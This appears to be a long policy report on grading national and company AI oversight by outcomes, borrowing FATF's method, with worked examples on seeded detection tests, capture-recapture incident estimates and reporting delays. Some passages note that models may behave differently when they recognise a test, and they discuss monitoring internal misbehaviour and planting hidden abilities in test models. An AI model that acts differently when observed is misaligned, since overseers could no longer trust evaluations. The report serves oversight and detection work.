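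Many of the index's indicators concern a company's written policies and how much it discloses. Earlier editions also used published benchmarks of how readily a model gives harmful answers. These come closer to measuring outcomes because they test the model itself. But a benchmark can't show how many people were harmed, and developers can train a model to do well on it. The institute also has a cause to promote, so readers have reason to check the grades for particular areas and the evidence behind them before relying on the overall ranking.

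The same week, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The story covered a new outside review, probably the same index, so it should not count as separate evidence. If the finding is right, it shows why reviewers should keep dated copies of each company's framework. Otherwise they can check only whether a company follows its current rules, and will miss that earlier rules were stricter.

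*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), the best-known study of whether companies kept their promises, covers an earlier set of commitments from 2023. It scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53%, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Companies may have scored low on this measure because their security was poor or because they disclosed little about it. FATF's assessors would treat the two cases alike, but they can see confidential evidence, while this study used only public information.

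### Scorecards for countries

Two papers from the summer of 2026 compare national rules on AI. Schwab and colleagues read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They searched for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a full search found nothing, so readers can tell a missing rule from one nobody looked for.

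Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were binding law. The table shows how the number of provisions falls when only those that could work are counted.

| Area | Provisions found | How many have some force |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 136 | 6 are binding law, and 2 of these reach the company that built the model |
| Banning a use, ability or result | 127 | 44% say how anyone would detect a breach |
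| Reporting serious incidents | 27 | 3 set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

Ninety of the 136 testing provisions allow or require companies to assess themselves, and only 30 provide for an independent tester. Most testing provisions specify a type of test but not what counts as passing. Only two provisions in the sample call for "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon.

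The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, but its detailed findings count an article of South Korea's AI act as such a requirement. Its framework also draws heavily on the EU AI Act, as the authors acknowledge, and this helps the EU come out as the most complete. Neither problem changes the main result that governments have written a lot about AI but made little of it compulsory.

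Schwab and colleagues grade the law and write almost nothing about its effects. They did not examine whether companies file the reports, whether authorities act on them, or whether regulators have enough staff and money. An expert told them that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a review of results could find that a voluntary guideline in Japan changes more conduct than a statute does elsewhere.

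*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring method for eight jurisdictions, including the United States and China. Evaluators collect all of a country's official AI policies up to a fixed date and grade them against 25 criteria, from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision). They must cite the text that supports each grade, which makes the grades easier to check than FATF's grades for results.

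The authors have not published a full set of country scores. They illustrate the method with one question, about legal force, on which the EU and South Korean acts would get a 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework a 2. They have not yet tested whether different evaluators would agree.

One of the method's five categories, "Effectiveness and Feasibility", covers whether a policy is ready to be carried out, including whether the regulator has a clear mandate, a budget and means of enforcement. FATF's reviews use "effectiveness" in a different sense. The paper states that a high score is not evidence that the policy achieved anything, and it leaves comparison with enforcement records and incident data to later work.

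By default, each category counts for 20% of the total, split equally among its criteria. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for 3.3%. If two countries scored 5 on everything, except that one scored 1 for enforceability, their totals would be 5.00 and 4.87. The authors advise readers to start with the separate category scores for reasons like this, but newspapers would probably report the totals.

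Prabhakar and colleagues also depart from FATF's burden of proof. When they can't tell whether a provision exists, they mark the question "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. This is fairer to countries whose documents are hard to find or translate, but in a review of results it would let a government protect its score by withholding evidence of poor results.

The table sorts these scorecards by the steps from law to outcome. For companies, "law" means their own written policies.

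| Scorecard | Whom it covers | What it mostly measures | Closest it comes to an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reports | Companies | Activity, as described by the company | A few test results |
| AI Safety Index | Nine companies | Law and activity | Benchmarks of harmful answers, in earlier editions |
| White House commitments study | 16 companies | Activity that companies disclosed | None |
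| Schwab and colleagues | Twenty jurisdictions | Law | None |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | Eight jurisdictions | Law, including formal powers and budgets | None |

None of the five systematically records a regulator's outputs, such as inspections or orders to delay a release, though these would be easier to collect than outcomes. The OECD also publishes an index of countries' progress in implementing its Recommendation on AI, and it already deals with both governments and companies, so it could host a fuller review.

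### Proposals to copy the Financial Action Task Force

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal, in which states would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so a country that wanted to trade with the group would have to help enforce its rules. The plan excludes military and intelligence systems.

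*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says a country could fail certification because its rules are too lax or because it doesn't enforce them. The proposal therefore goes beyond paper compliance, but it doesn't set out separate grades for results, and a country could enforce its rules diligently without making AI any safer. Certification is also a yes-or-no decision, which gives less information than FATF's 51 grades and makes each decision more contentious.

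*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a broader survey by Ho and co-authors published in the same year, considers four institutions. One would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor whether they did. The paper uses FATF as one of its models for the monitoring. It treats monitoring as a matter of compliance with standards and does not develop a method for grading results.

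In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, argues that FATF grew from a small G7 effort into a global one by admitting countries such as China and working through regional bodies. Shankar argues that the Hiroshima process could do the same, with AI safety institutes playing the role that financial intelligence units play against money laundering. Shankar mentions that FATF assesses both compliance and effectiveness, but does not propose two sets of grades for AI, and warns that FATF's lists would not carry over easily.

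In *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposed a new forum under the G20, which includes China. Members would agree on non-binding standards and review each other's regulators. Countries that fell short would lose business and investment as companies saw them as riskier. SCSP says peer review would press countries to follow the common terms, but doesn't say whether reviewers would look at results.

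Under its voting rules, companies with models above a computing threshold would be full members and hold a third of the votes. States would share the other two thirds in proportion to how many such companies they host, with at least one vote each. If six qualifying companies were American and four were Chinese, and ten other states hosted none, the American government would have 6 of the 20 state votes, which is a fifth of all votes. American companies would have another fifth if each company had an equal vote. These rules might persuade powerful countries and companies to join, but they would give companies a large say over the standards for their own regulators.

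None of these plans has produced a working body. The Hiroshima process has come closest to following Shankar's advice. By January 2026 its Friends Group had grown to 57 countries and one region, according to Bogen and colleagues. But these countries have only agreed to support principles, not to be graded.

### Different rules and few countries to review

Governments have not settled even basic definitions for AI, let alone a common list of rules like FATF's. The EU and California set different computing thresholds and use different categories of harm, and California's "critical safety incident" has no direct European counterpart. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to the risk that people lose control of an AI system:

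- The United Arab Emirates' ethics guidance says AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously.
- New South Wales, in Australia, asks for limits on self-replication and for a switch that stops the system immediately.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.
- The EU's code tells developers not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

These rules share no threshold, so an assessor could not apply one checklist to all of them. But they seem intended to achieve much the same result, and governments might agree more easily on a few results than on the rules for reaching them. Existing texts also overlap somewhat. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, which found that 80% of the questions in the new Hiroshima questionnaire relate to EU requirements. Of those questions, 58% matched the requirements strongly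 or partly, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire.

Another problem is that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues put both companies below the 10^26 threshold. FATF can compare banking supervision in about 200 jurisdictions, whereas a review of how governments supervise frontier developers would have two main subjects, which are rivals. Few assessors from other countries would have supervised such developers themselves.

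A review could still assess how other countries investigate incidents, set conditions for companies that sell there, and control who uses large data centres on their territory. But not every outcome would apply to every country, so an AI review, unlike a FATF review, would probably need to allow "not applicable" as a grade for results and forbid using it to avoid hard questions.

### What could take the place of pressure from banks

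No regulator currently fines a company for using a model from a badly supervised country, so AI has no equivalent of the pressure that banks put on listed countries. Investors therefore do not yet have a strong reason to leave such a country, although SCSP expects that they would.

Trager and colleagues avoid this problem by having governments apply the pressure directly. But their import ban would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer inspecting a car can't see whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country. If a small state failed certification, other countries could also refuse its AI products without much trouble, whereas refusing all goods made with American AI would disrupt most of their own companies.

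Chips are easier to control because few companies can make the most advanced ones. The countries that host those companies therefore have a lot of power over countries that want to build data centres, but much less over each other. The decision about who gets chips also rests with a few governments that have other uses for that power. The United States adopted a rule in January 2025 that would have sorted countries by their access to advanced chips. It withdrew the rule before it took effect and changed its controls on China again later that year, as Prabhakar and colleagues recount. A country that improved its oversight to get chips could not be sure the offer would last.

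Access to a large market such as the EU is the other obvious source of leverage, and researchers disagree about how well it works. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and add paperwork for European customers. The EU would then get better documents but not a safer model. They also cite the opposite view, that the European code requires changes to the model itself and companies will not pay to build a separate version for each market. The second view seems more plausible for safety training and security, which are built into the model or the company's systems, than for risk assessments, which a company can write for one regulator alone.

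Shankar raises the possibility of limiting access to advanced models or cloud computing in countries where their use is risky, but says the G7 would first have to agree on much more of its AI and data policy. Like chip controls, such limits would also mainly affect countries that use AI rather than the two countries that build most of it.

Government purchasing is a weaker form of pressure but an easier one to start with. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could consider a company's Hiroshima report when buying AI. Japan already requires testing through its procurement rules, which bind only companies that sell to the state. A group of governments could agree to buy frontier models only from developers whose home regulator had passed a review. Developers would then have a commercial reason to want a competent regulator, much as banks in listed countries lobby for reform. The pressure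 would depend on how much those governments spend and whether they would give up the best model if its developer's regulator failed its review.

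## Outcome indicators for AI oversight

Governments that wanted to grade the results of AI oversight would have to devise most of the measures themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), one of the newest comparisons of countries, assessed 24 of them on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. But it measures what it calls "readiness", so a country can do well by having a reporting channel even if nobody uses it.

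The six outcomes below illustrate what a review of results could look like. No government or international body has adopted them. The table follows FATF's template but gives only one core issue for each outcome, where FATF usually has several.

| Outcome | Core issue | Indicators | Data source | Place on the chain | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorities understand the risks | How well do authorities know which dangers are most serious, and adjust their work accordingly? | Share of serious incidents that fall under one of the government's ten highest-ranked risks | Dated risk assessments; incident records | Activity | List risks so vague that they cover almost anything |
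| 2. Developers or authorities find dangerous capabilities before anyone uses a model, including the developer's own staff | How reliably do tests find these capabilities in time? | Share of models tested before first internal use; share of planted problems found | Developers' test and usage records; seeded tests | Testing is activity; finding the problems is closer to an outcome | Call early use "research"; plant easy problems |
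| 3. Developers apply the safeguards they promise | To what extent do the promised safeguards work in the systems people use? | Share of sampled promises kept | Audits of live systems | Outcome | Promise less; tighten up just before an audit |
| 4. Developers and authorities detect, report and learn from incidents | How much of what goes wrong reaches the regulator, how fast, and how often does it happen again? | Estimated share of incidents the regulator knows about; reporting delay | Regulator's log; independent databases | Reporting is activity; fewer repeats are an outcome | Define incidents narrowly; start the clock late |
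| 5. Developers correct breaches, or authorities punish them | How often does a finding lead to a lasting correction? | Share of breaches still fixed six months later | Case files; repeat inspections | Orders and fines are outputs; lasting fixes are an outcome | Pursue easy cases; close files on a promise |
| 6. Authorities share warnings across borders | How often do warnings reach other countries in time to be useful? | Time from discovery to warning; share of warnings that recipients acted on | Time-stamped messages; feedback from recipients | Warnings are outputs; action on them is an outcome | Send many trivial warnings |

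None of the six indicators measures whether a country has avoided a catastrophe, because a few years without a rare event are weak evidence of safety. Like FATF's method, the table relies on an untested assumption, in this case that countries with good results on the six indicators are less likely to suffer a catastrophe.

### Risks and tests before internal use

Reviewers can check a government's understanding of its risks against later events. Suppose a government ranks its ten most serious AI risks in January 2027, and nine of the next 12 serious incidents fall under one of them. That would be decent evidence of understanding if the list was specific. An entry such as "misuse of AI" would cover nearly anything, so before any incident happens, reviewers should decide which entries are too broad to count.

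Tests for dangerous capabilities have to come early, because developers often use a model themselves long before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Tests finished the day before a public release come too late to protect the developer's own systems. Internal use can also be riskier than public use, because staff may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters and give those versions access to the company's code and training systems.

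The share of models that developers test before first internal use would reveal late testing, but "first use" is hard to define. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that neither law defines the word. Developers can also change internal models continuously, without the separate versions that customers expect of a public product. Under the EU's rules, the company decides which changes are "material" enough to require a new assessment. Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by counting from an event that leaves a record, such as the first time a model gets permission to change the company's code.

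Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It would cover what the model can do, how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, and what misbehaviour its permissions and the company's monitoring would allow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a similar list, covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Most of these items describe activity rather than outcomes. Reviewers would probably learn more from logs of actual misbehaviour, which are closer to an outcome, than from a description of the monitoring system. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good test results may overstate how safely a model behaves in ordinary use.

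### Whether developers keep their promises

Existing scores for companies' safety frameworks are based on the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for having outsiders repeat its tests of safeguards, because its framework didn't mention the practice. Such a score doesn't show whether a company follows the practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and examines how outsiders could check. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

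An auditor could start by turning each promise into a statement that they can check against records. Suppose a developer promises that a person will review every request its software flags as weapons-related. The auditor draws 50 flagged requests at random from the past three months and finds a record of human review for 41 of them, or 82%. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards gives the auditor nothing to sample. Reviewers should therefore publish both the number of promises specific enough to check and the share of those that the developer kept. On the share alone, a developer that kept two easy promises (100%) would look better than one that kept 16 of 20 demanding promises (80%).

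The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to non-public information and an examination of the whole company, including its internal use of AI. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception that would matter to their conclusions, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from more auditing, though their estimate of current practice is unflattering to the field.

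An international review could use this scale to give the level of assurance next to each finding. A finding that a developer kept 82% of its checkable promises means much less if the developer chose which records the reviewers saw. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should name the system version the auditor examined.

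### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, reviewers plant known problems and measure how many of them a regime finds. For example, they might train 20 copies of a small model to have a hidden ability, such as solving puzzles in an invented code, that stands in for a dangerous one. They would mix these with 20 ordinary copies and ask a national testing institute to pick out the altered ones. Reviewers need the ordinary copies to measure false alarms, because an institute that flagged every model would find all 20 altered ones. Researchers used placebo emails as a similar baseline when they tested company agents and banks undercover.

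The reviewers would need their own safeguards. The planted ability should be harmless, a few senior officials should know about the test, and the reviewers should be able to stop it before anyone acts on a false alarm.

Suppose the institute finds 14 of the 20 altered copies. Its detection rate is 70%, but 20 cases are few, and it might have done better or worse with another 20. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas for small samples. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of planted problems and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

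(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, this gives (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%. The institute may be missing anywhere from about one in seven to about half of such problems.

| Planted problems found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
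| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

A test of this size can distinguish a country that finds four problems from one that finds 14, but it can't rank countries that find 14 and 17. Reviewers would need to plant about 120 problems in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 70% and 85%. Seeded tests therefore seem better suited to exposing serious failures than to ranking countries.

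The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. If all 20 copies hide their ability in the same way, an institute that knows the method will find every one, and the reviewers have in effect run one test. The overall 70% can also hide a serious weakness, because an institute could reach 14 by finding 13 of 15 easy problems and only one of five hard ones. Reviewers should report the easy and hard groups separately, and someone other than the government under review should choose the cases.

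### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

A regulator's log contains only reported incidents. If an independent organisation keeps a second list, reviewers can use the overlap between the two to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose the regulator logs 40 incidents in a year, an independent database lists 30, and 12 appear in both. The regulator logged 12 of the database's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also logged 40% of the incidents missing from the database, its 40 entries are 40% of the total. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

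| | In the database | Not in the database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the regulator's log | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not in the regulator's log | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12 incidents. If the database's 30 incidents were a random sample, the regulator's share would have a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%, and the total could be roughly 70 to 160.

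In *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022) tried the method on deaths from accidents at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths, the national register of causes of death had 141, and 98 were in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 246, which is 32 more than the 214 deaths on the two lists combined. Two registers of compensation claims turned up exactly 32 more. The match was partly luck, because pairing the inspectorate with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265, and some deaths may be in none of the four registers. Still, the inspectorate had missed about 30% of the known deaths even though employers were legally required to report them, and a near miss inside an AI company is much easier to overlook than a death.

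The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. AI incidents would often break this assumption. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A regulator probably hears more about those companies too. The lists then overlap too much, so the estimated total is too low and the regulator seems to know about a larger share of incidents than it does.

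The error can be large. Suppose six of the 12 shared incidents are in the database only because the regulator announced them. Without those six, the database would have listed 24 incidents, six of them shared with the regulator. The estimated total would be 40 × 24 / 6 = 160, and the regulator's share would fall from 40% to 25%. *Legionnaires' disease*, a Belgian study of how completely doctors and laboratories reported that illness, had a similar problem. The microbiologists who supplied its second list also had a legal duty to report cases, so the study may have overstated how complete the official reports were.

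Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If developers used a confidential channel mainly for incidents that journalists hadn't found, the overlap would be too small. With the original lists, an overlap of six would give an estimated total of 200, and the regulator would look worse than it was. Failing to recognise that two entries describe the same incident has the same effect.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because researchers need a third to check whether the first two depend on each other. For AI, the third could be insurance claims or whistleblower reports.

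An experiment with AI agents shows how much the choice of records matters. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping records to estimate how many actions a group of agents had taken, in a system where the true number was known. The main test combined two activity logs with a record of what the agents had changed. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Another 23 runs failed data checks, and counting them as misses lowers the figure to 90%. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The components that carried the logs had failed at the same time, so both logs had lost many of the same actions.

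In further tests with simulated losses, the estimates failed when Theodoro matched records inexactly or when some kinds of action were more likely to go missing, and the failure could not be detected from the results. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the lists are independent by looking at how the information in each was collected. They should present the result as a rough range and say whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

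### Reporting delay

A late report can leave other developers exposed to the same fault for months. According to Delaney and colleagues, California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, while the EU's Code of Practice allows two to 15 days depending on severity. New York allows 72 hours, according to Kwon and Casper.

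FATF suggests that assessors look at the average time banks take to report a suspicious transaction after detecting it, but an average can hide the worst cases. The table shows two invented countries with 20 incidents each.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting delays | 18 incidents after 3 days, 2 after 120 days | All 20 after 15 days |
| Average | 14.7 days | 15 days |
| Median | 3 days | 15 days |
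| Average of the slowest tenth | 120 days | 15 days |

The average reporting delays are nearly the same, but Country A's median delay, the middle value when incidents are sorted by delay, is much shorter. However, two of its incidents took four months to report. Country A probably has the better system if those were minor software faults, but if they were the two most serious incidents of the year, it has a dangerous habit of delaying bad news. Reviewers need the median to see what normally happens and the slowest tenth to choose which incident files to examine.

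Reviewers also have to decide whether to measure reporting time from the incident or from its discovery. A developer that discovers a January break-in in April and reports it the next day was slow to notice it but quick to report it. California's form would not show this, because SB 53 doesn't require the date of discovery. The part of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal website, requires a report to include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Adding the date of discovery would take developers almost no effort.

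Recent figures also make reporting look faster than it is. On December 31, the only November incidents on record are those reported within two months, so November's delays seem short. Reviewers can avoid this by leaving out incidents from the last six months and counting only delays of up to six months for the rest. Incidents that are never reported have no delay to measure, so a country where developers report only the easy cases could look fast. It therefore makes sense to publish the delay next to the estimated share of incidents that reach the regulator.

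### When more reports are good news

A rise in reported incidents can mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that the regulator is hearing about a larger share of incidents. In the invented country above, the regulator logged 40 incidents out of an estimated 100. Suppose that a year later it logs 60, the database lists 28, and 21 appear in both. The estimated total is now 60 × 28 / 21 = 80. Reports rose by 50% while estimated incidents fell by 20%. If use of AI also doubled, the rate of incidents per use fell by 60%. Both totals are uncertain enough that reviewers would want other evidence before concluding that incidents fell.

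| Evidence | If detection improved | If AI caused more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of incidents known to the regulator | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Share of planted problems found | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Type of incident | Near misses and minor incidents rise fastest | Severe incidents rise too |
| Who notices first | More often the developer or regulator | More often victims and journalists |

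Severe incidents are the most useful outcome indicator because they are the hardest to hide. If reports of near misses triple while reports of injuries don't change, the increase is more likely to come from better reporting than from more danger. But severe incidents may be too few to show a trend, and detection can improve while harm increases.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separated harm from use in a real case. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among American users who sought support with such thoughts. In the OECD's database of AI incidents, which collects news stories, matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

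They then estimated the number of conversations from public figures on chatbot use.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful or inadequate answer | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose, but harm per conversation fell by almost half. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put a 59% probability on use having grown while harm per use fell, and 10% on both having grown. In the remaining 32%, they could not determine the direction from the data.

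The case demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about chatbots. It has no independent count of bad answers. Instead, it applies to every chatbot the share from OpenAI's published tests of its own models on especially difficult conversations. The whole improvement therefore comes from one company's account of its own products. A regulator could measure this much better if it could sample real conversations while protecting users' privacy.

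The method also works less well for deliberate attacks, because most failed ones go unreported. The paper could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or for scams using faked video. It also stresses that the rate can fall while the number of people harmed grows, so reviewers should publish both.

An incident count also depends on who is looking and what they treat as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of failures by AI agents, gets more of its records from one research site than from any other source. It records a malware campaign once, whether the campaign had one victim or thousands. Companies that disclose their problems openly also appear more often, so ranking companies by number of entries would put them at a disadvantage.

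### Lasting corrections and useful warnings

Regulators can easily count their orders and fines, but finding out whether anything changed takes more work. Suppose a regulator finds 20 breaches and issues 20 orders. Developers say they have fixed 18, but inspectors who return six months later find that only 11 are still fixed. The regulator has acted on 100% of the breaches and developers have reported fixing 90%, but the rate that matters is the 55% that stayed fixed. In ICAO's aviation audits, countries scored lowest on resolving the safety problems they had found, which suggests that lasting fixes deserve attention.

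A high rate is less impressive if the regulator looked only for minor breaches, such as late paperwork. Assessors should consider how serious the cases were and whether developers changed a model, delayed a release or tightened access as a result. A year without fines could mean that developers obeyed the rules or that nobody enforced them, and the audits of promised safeguards would help assessors tell which.

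FATF's outcome on international cooperation is a useful model for rating cross-border warnings. Its assessors look at how many requests a country received, granted and refused, how quickly it answered, and whether it sent useful information without being asked. Sending information unasked matters most for AI, because a foreign authority can't request details of a fault it has never heard of. Reviewers could ask recipients when each warning arrived, whether they already knew about the fault, and what they did with the warning. If a country sent 50 warnings and its partners acted on two, the other 48 may have been unhelpful, or the partners may have failed to act on good ones, so reviewers would have to read some of them.

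### Making the indicators harder to game

Once an indicator affects a country's grade, officials and developers have a reason to improve the number in the easiest way, which is probably to change a definition. A law that defines incidents narrowly produces few reports, as *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) shows for SB 53. Reviewers should therefore use one definition for all countries and count incidents that the national law leaves out.

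Reviewers can also pair indicators so that cheating on one worsens the result on another. A developer that starts counting late will report a short delay, but its logs may show that staff were discussing the problem weeks earlier. A regulator that ignores minor incidents will have a shorter list of incidents, but also a lower estimated share of incidents known. Pairing doesn't help if the same people supply both numbers, so at least one number in each pair should come from outside the government and the developer.

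Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect the criteria against gaming. This conflicts somewhat with fairness, because countries should know what a review will grade. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the outcomes, core issues and formulas in advance, but keep secret the planted problems, the records to be sampled and the dates of some checks.

Preparation for a review can be useful and isn't always gaming. RUSI describes how the British Treasury developed an "Effectiveness Framework" to collect data on anti-money-laundering supervision, presumably to prepare for the country's next FATF evaluation. If the prospect of an AI review led regulators to record discovery dates and return to check on fixes, they would learn something useful before the assessors arrived.

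The numbers should inform a grade without determining it. If 70% detection automatically earned a "substantial", the grade would depend on which problems were planted and would ignore the wide interval around the result. Assessors could instead explain how they weighed the evidence, as FATF assessors do. To keep different teams consistent, they could also agree beforehand on a few results that would rule out a good grade, such as a failure to notice any of the most serious planted problems.

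### What reviewers could collect now

Some of these data already exist. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. National Law Review reports that the office will start publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents by January 1, 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other two states whose frontier AI laws cover incident reporting.

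*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called incident reporting a "critical first step" towards judging regulation by data. The new laws only partly help outside reviewers do this. Reviewers could use anonymised summaries to see whether reports are rising, but they could not reliably match the summaries to entries in a public database, so they could not estimate how many incidents the regulator missed. In the EU, companies' reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine or publish them.

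| Indicator | What reviewers could use now | What would need new legal access or consent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of serious risks | Published risk assessments and public incident databases | Classified assessments |
| Tests before internal use | Developers' published reports; regulators' own reading of confidential summaries | Usage records and test data to verify the summaries |
| Planted problems found | Tests of a public institute that volunteers | Tests inside a developer, or of a regulator that has not agreed |
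| Promises kept | Dated copies of published frameworks; voluntary audits | Random samples from live systems |
| Share of incidents known | A rough check by the regulator itself against public databases | Identifiable records for assessors from other countries |
| Reporting delay | Regulators' own calculations from incident dates and filing dates | Discovery dates and the logs to confirm them |
| Lasting fixes | Regulators' case files, if the government releases them | Repeat inspections inside developers |
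| Useful warnings | Surveys of authorities that received them | Classified warnings |

The largest gap is access to developers. Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and that neither law sets up independent verification. A regulator may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer tested its models in time, let alone prove it to a foreign assessor. SB 53 also restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. This is reasonable, since the reports could help thieves and hostile insiders. Delaney and colleagues therefore propose putting information about insider threats in a confidential annex.

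California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight on November 18. Three changes to the law would most help measure results: requiring developers to give the discovery date of each incident, letting regulators share identifiable records with assessors under confidentiality rules, and letting independent auditors sample live systems. The audits are the only change that would require much new work from developers, but also the only one that would let reviewers check whether promised safeguards are working.

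## A trial assessment on the record of 2025 and 2026

The events of 2025 and 2026 provide enough real cases to try out the two grades. The trial below uses only public evidence, and there is no agreed standard to grade against, so it tests the method and should not be read as a verdict on the United States or the European Union. The grade for law depends on whether developers have binding duties to assess dangerous models and report serious incidents, and whether an authority can enforce those duties. The grade for results depends mainly on whether anyone finds incidents and gets faults corrected.

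### United States: practice ahead of law

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. Under the framework, developers could ask the government whether a model was covered. They could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

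Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that week. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over access to government records, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never used this authority on an AI model. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

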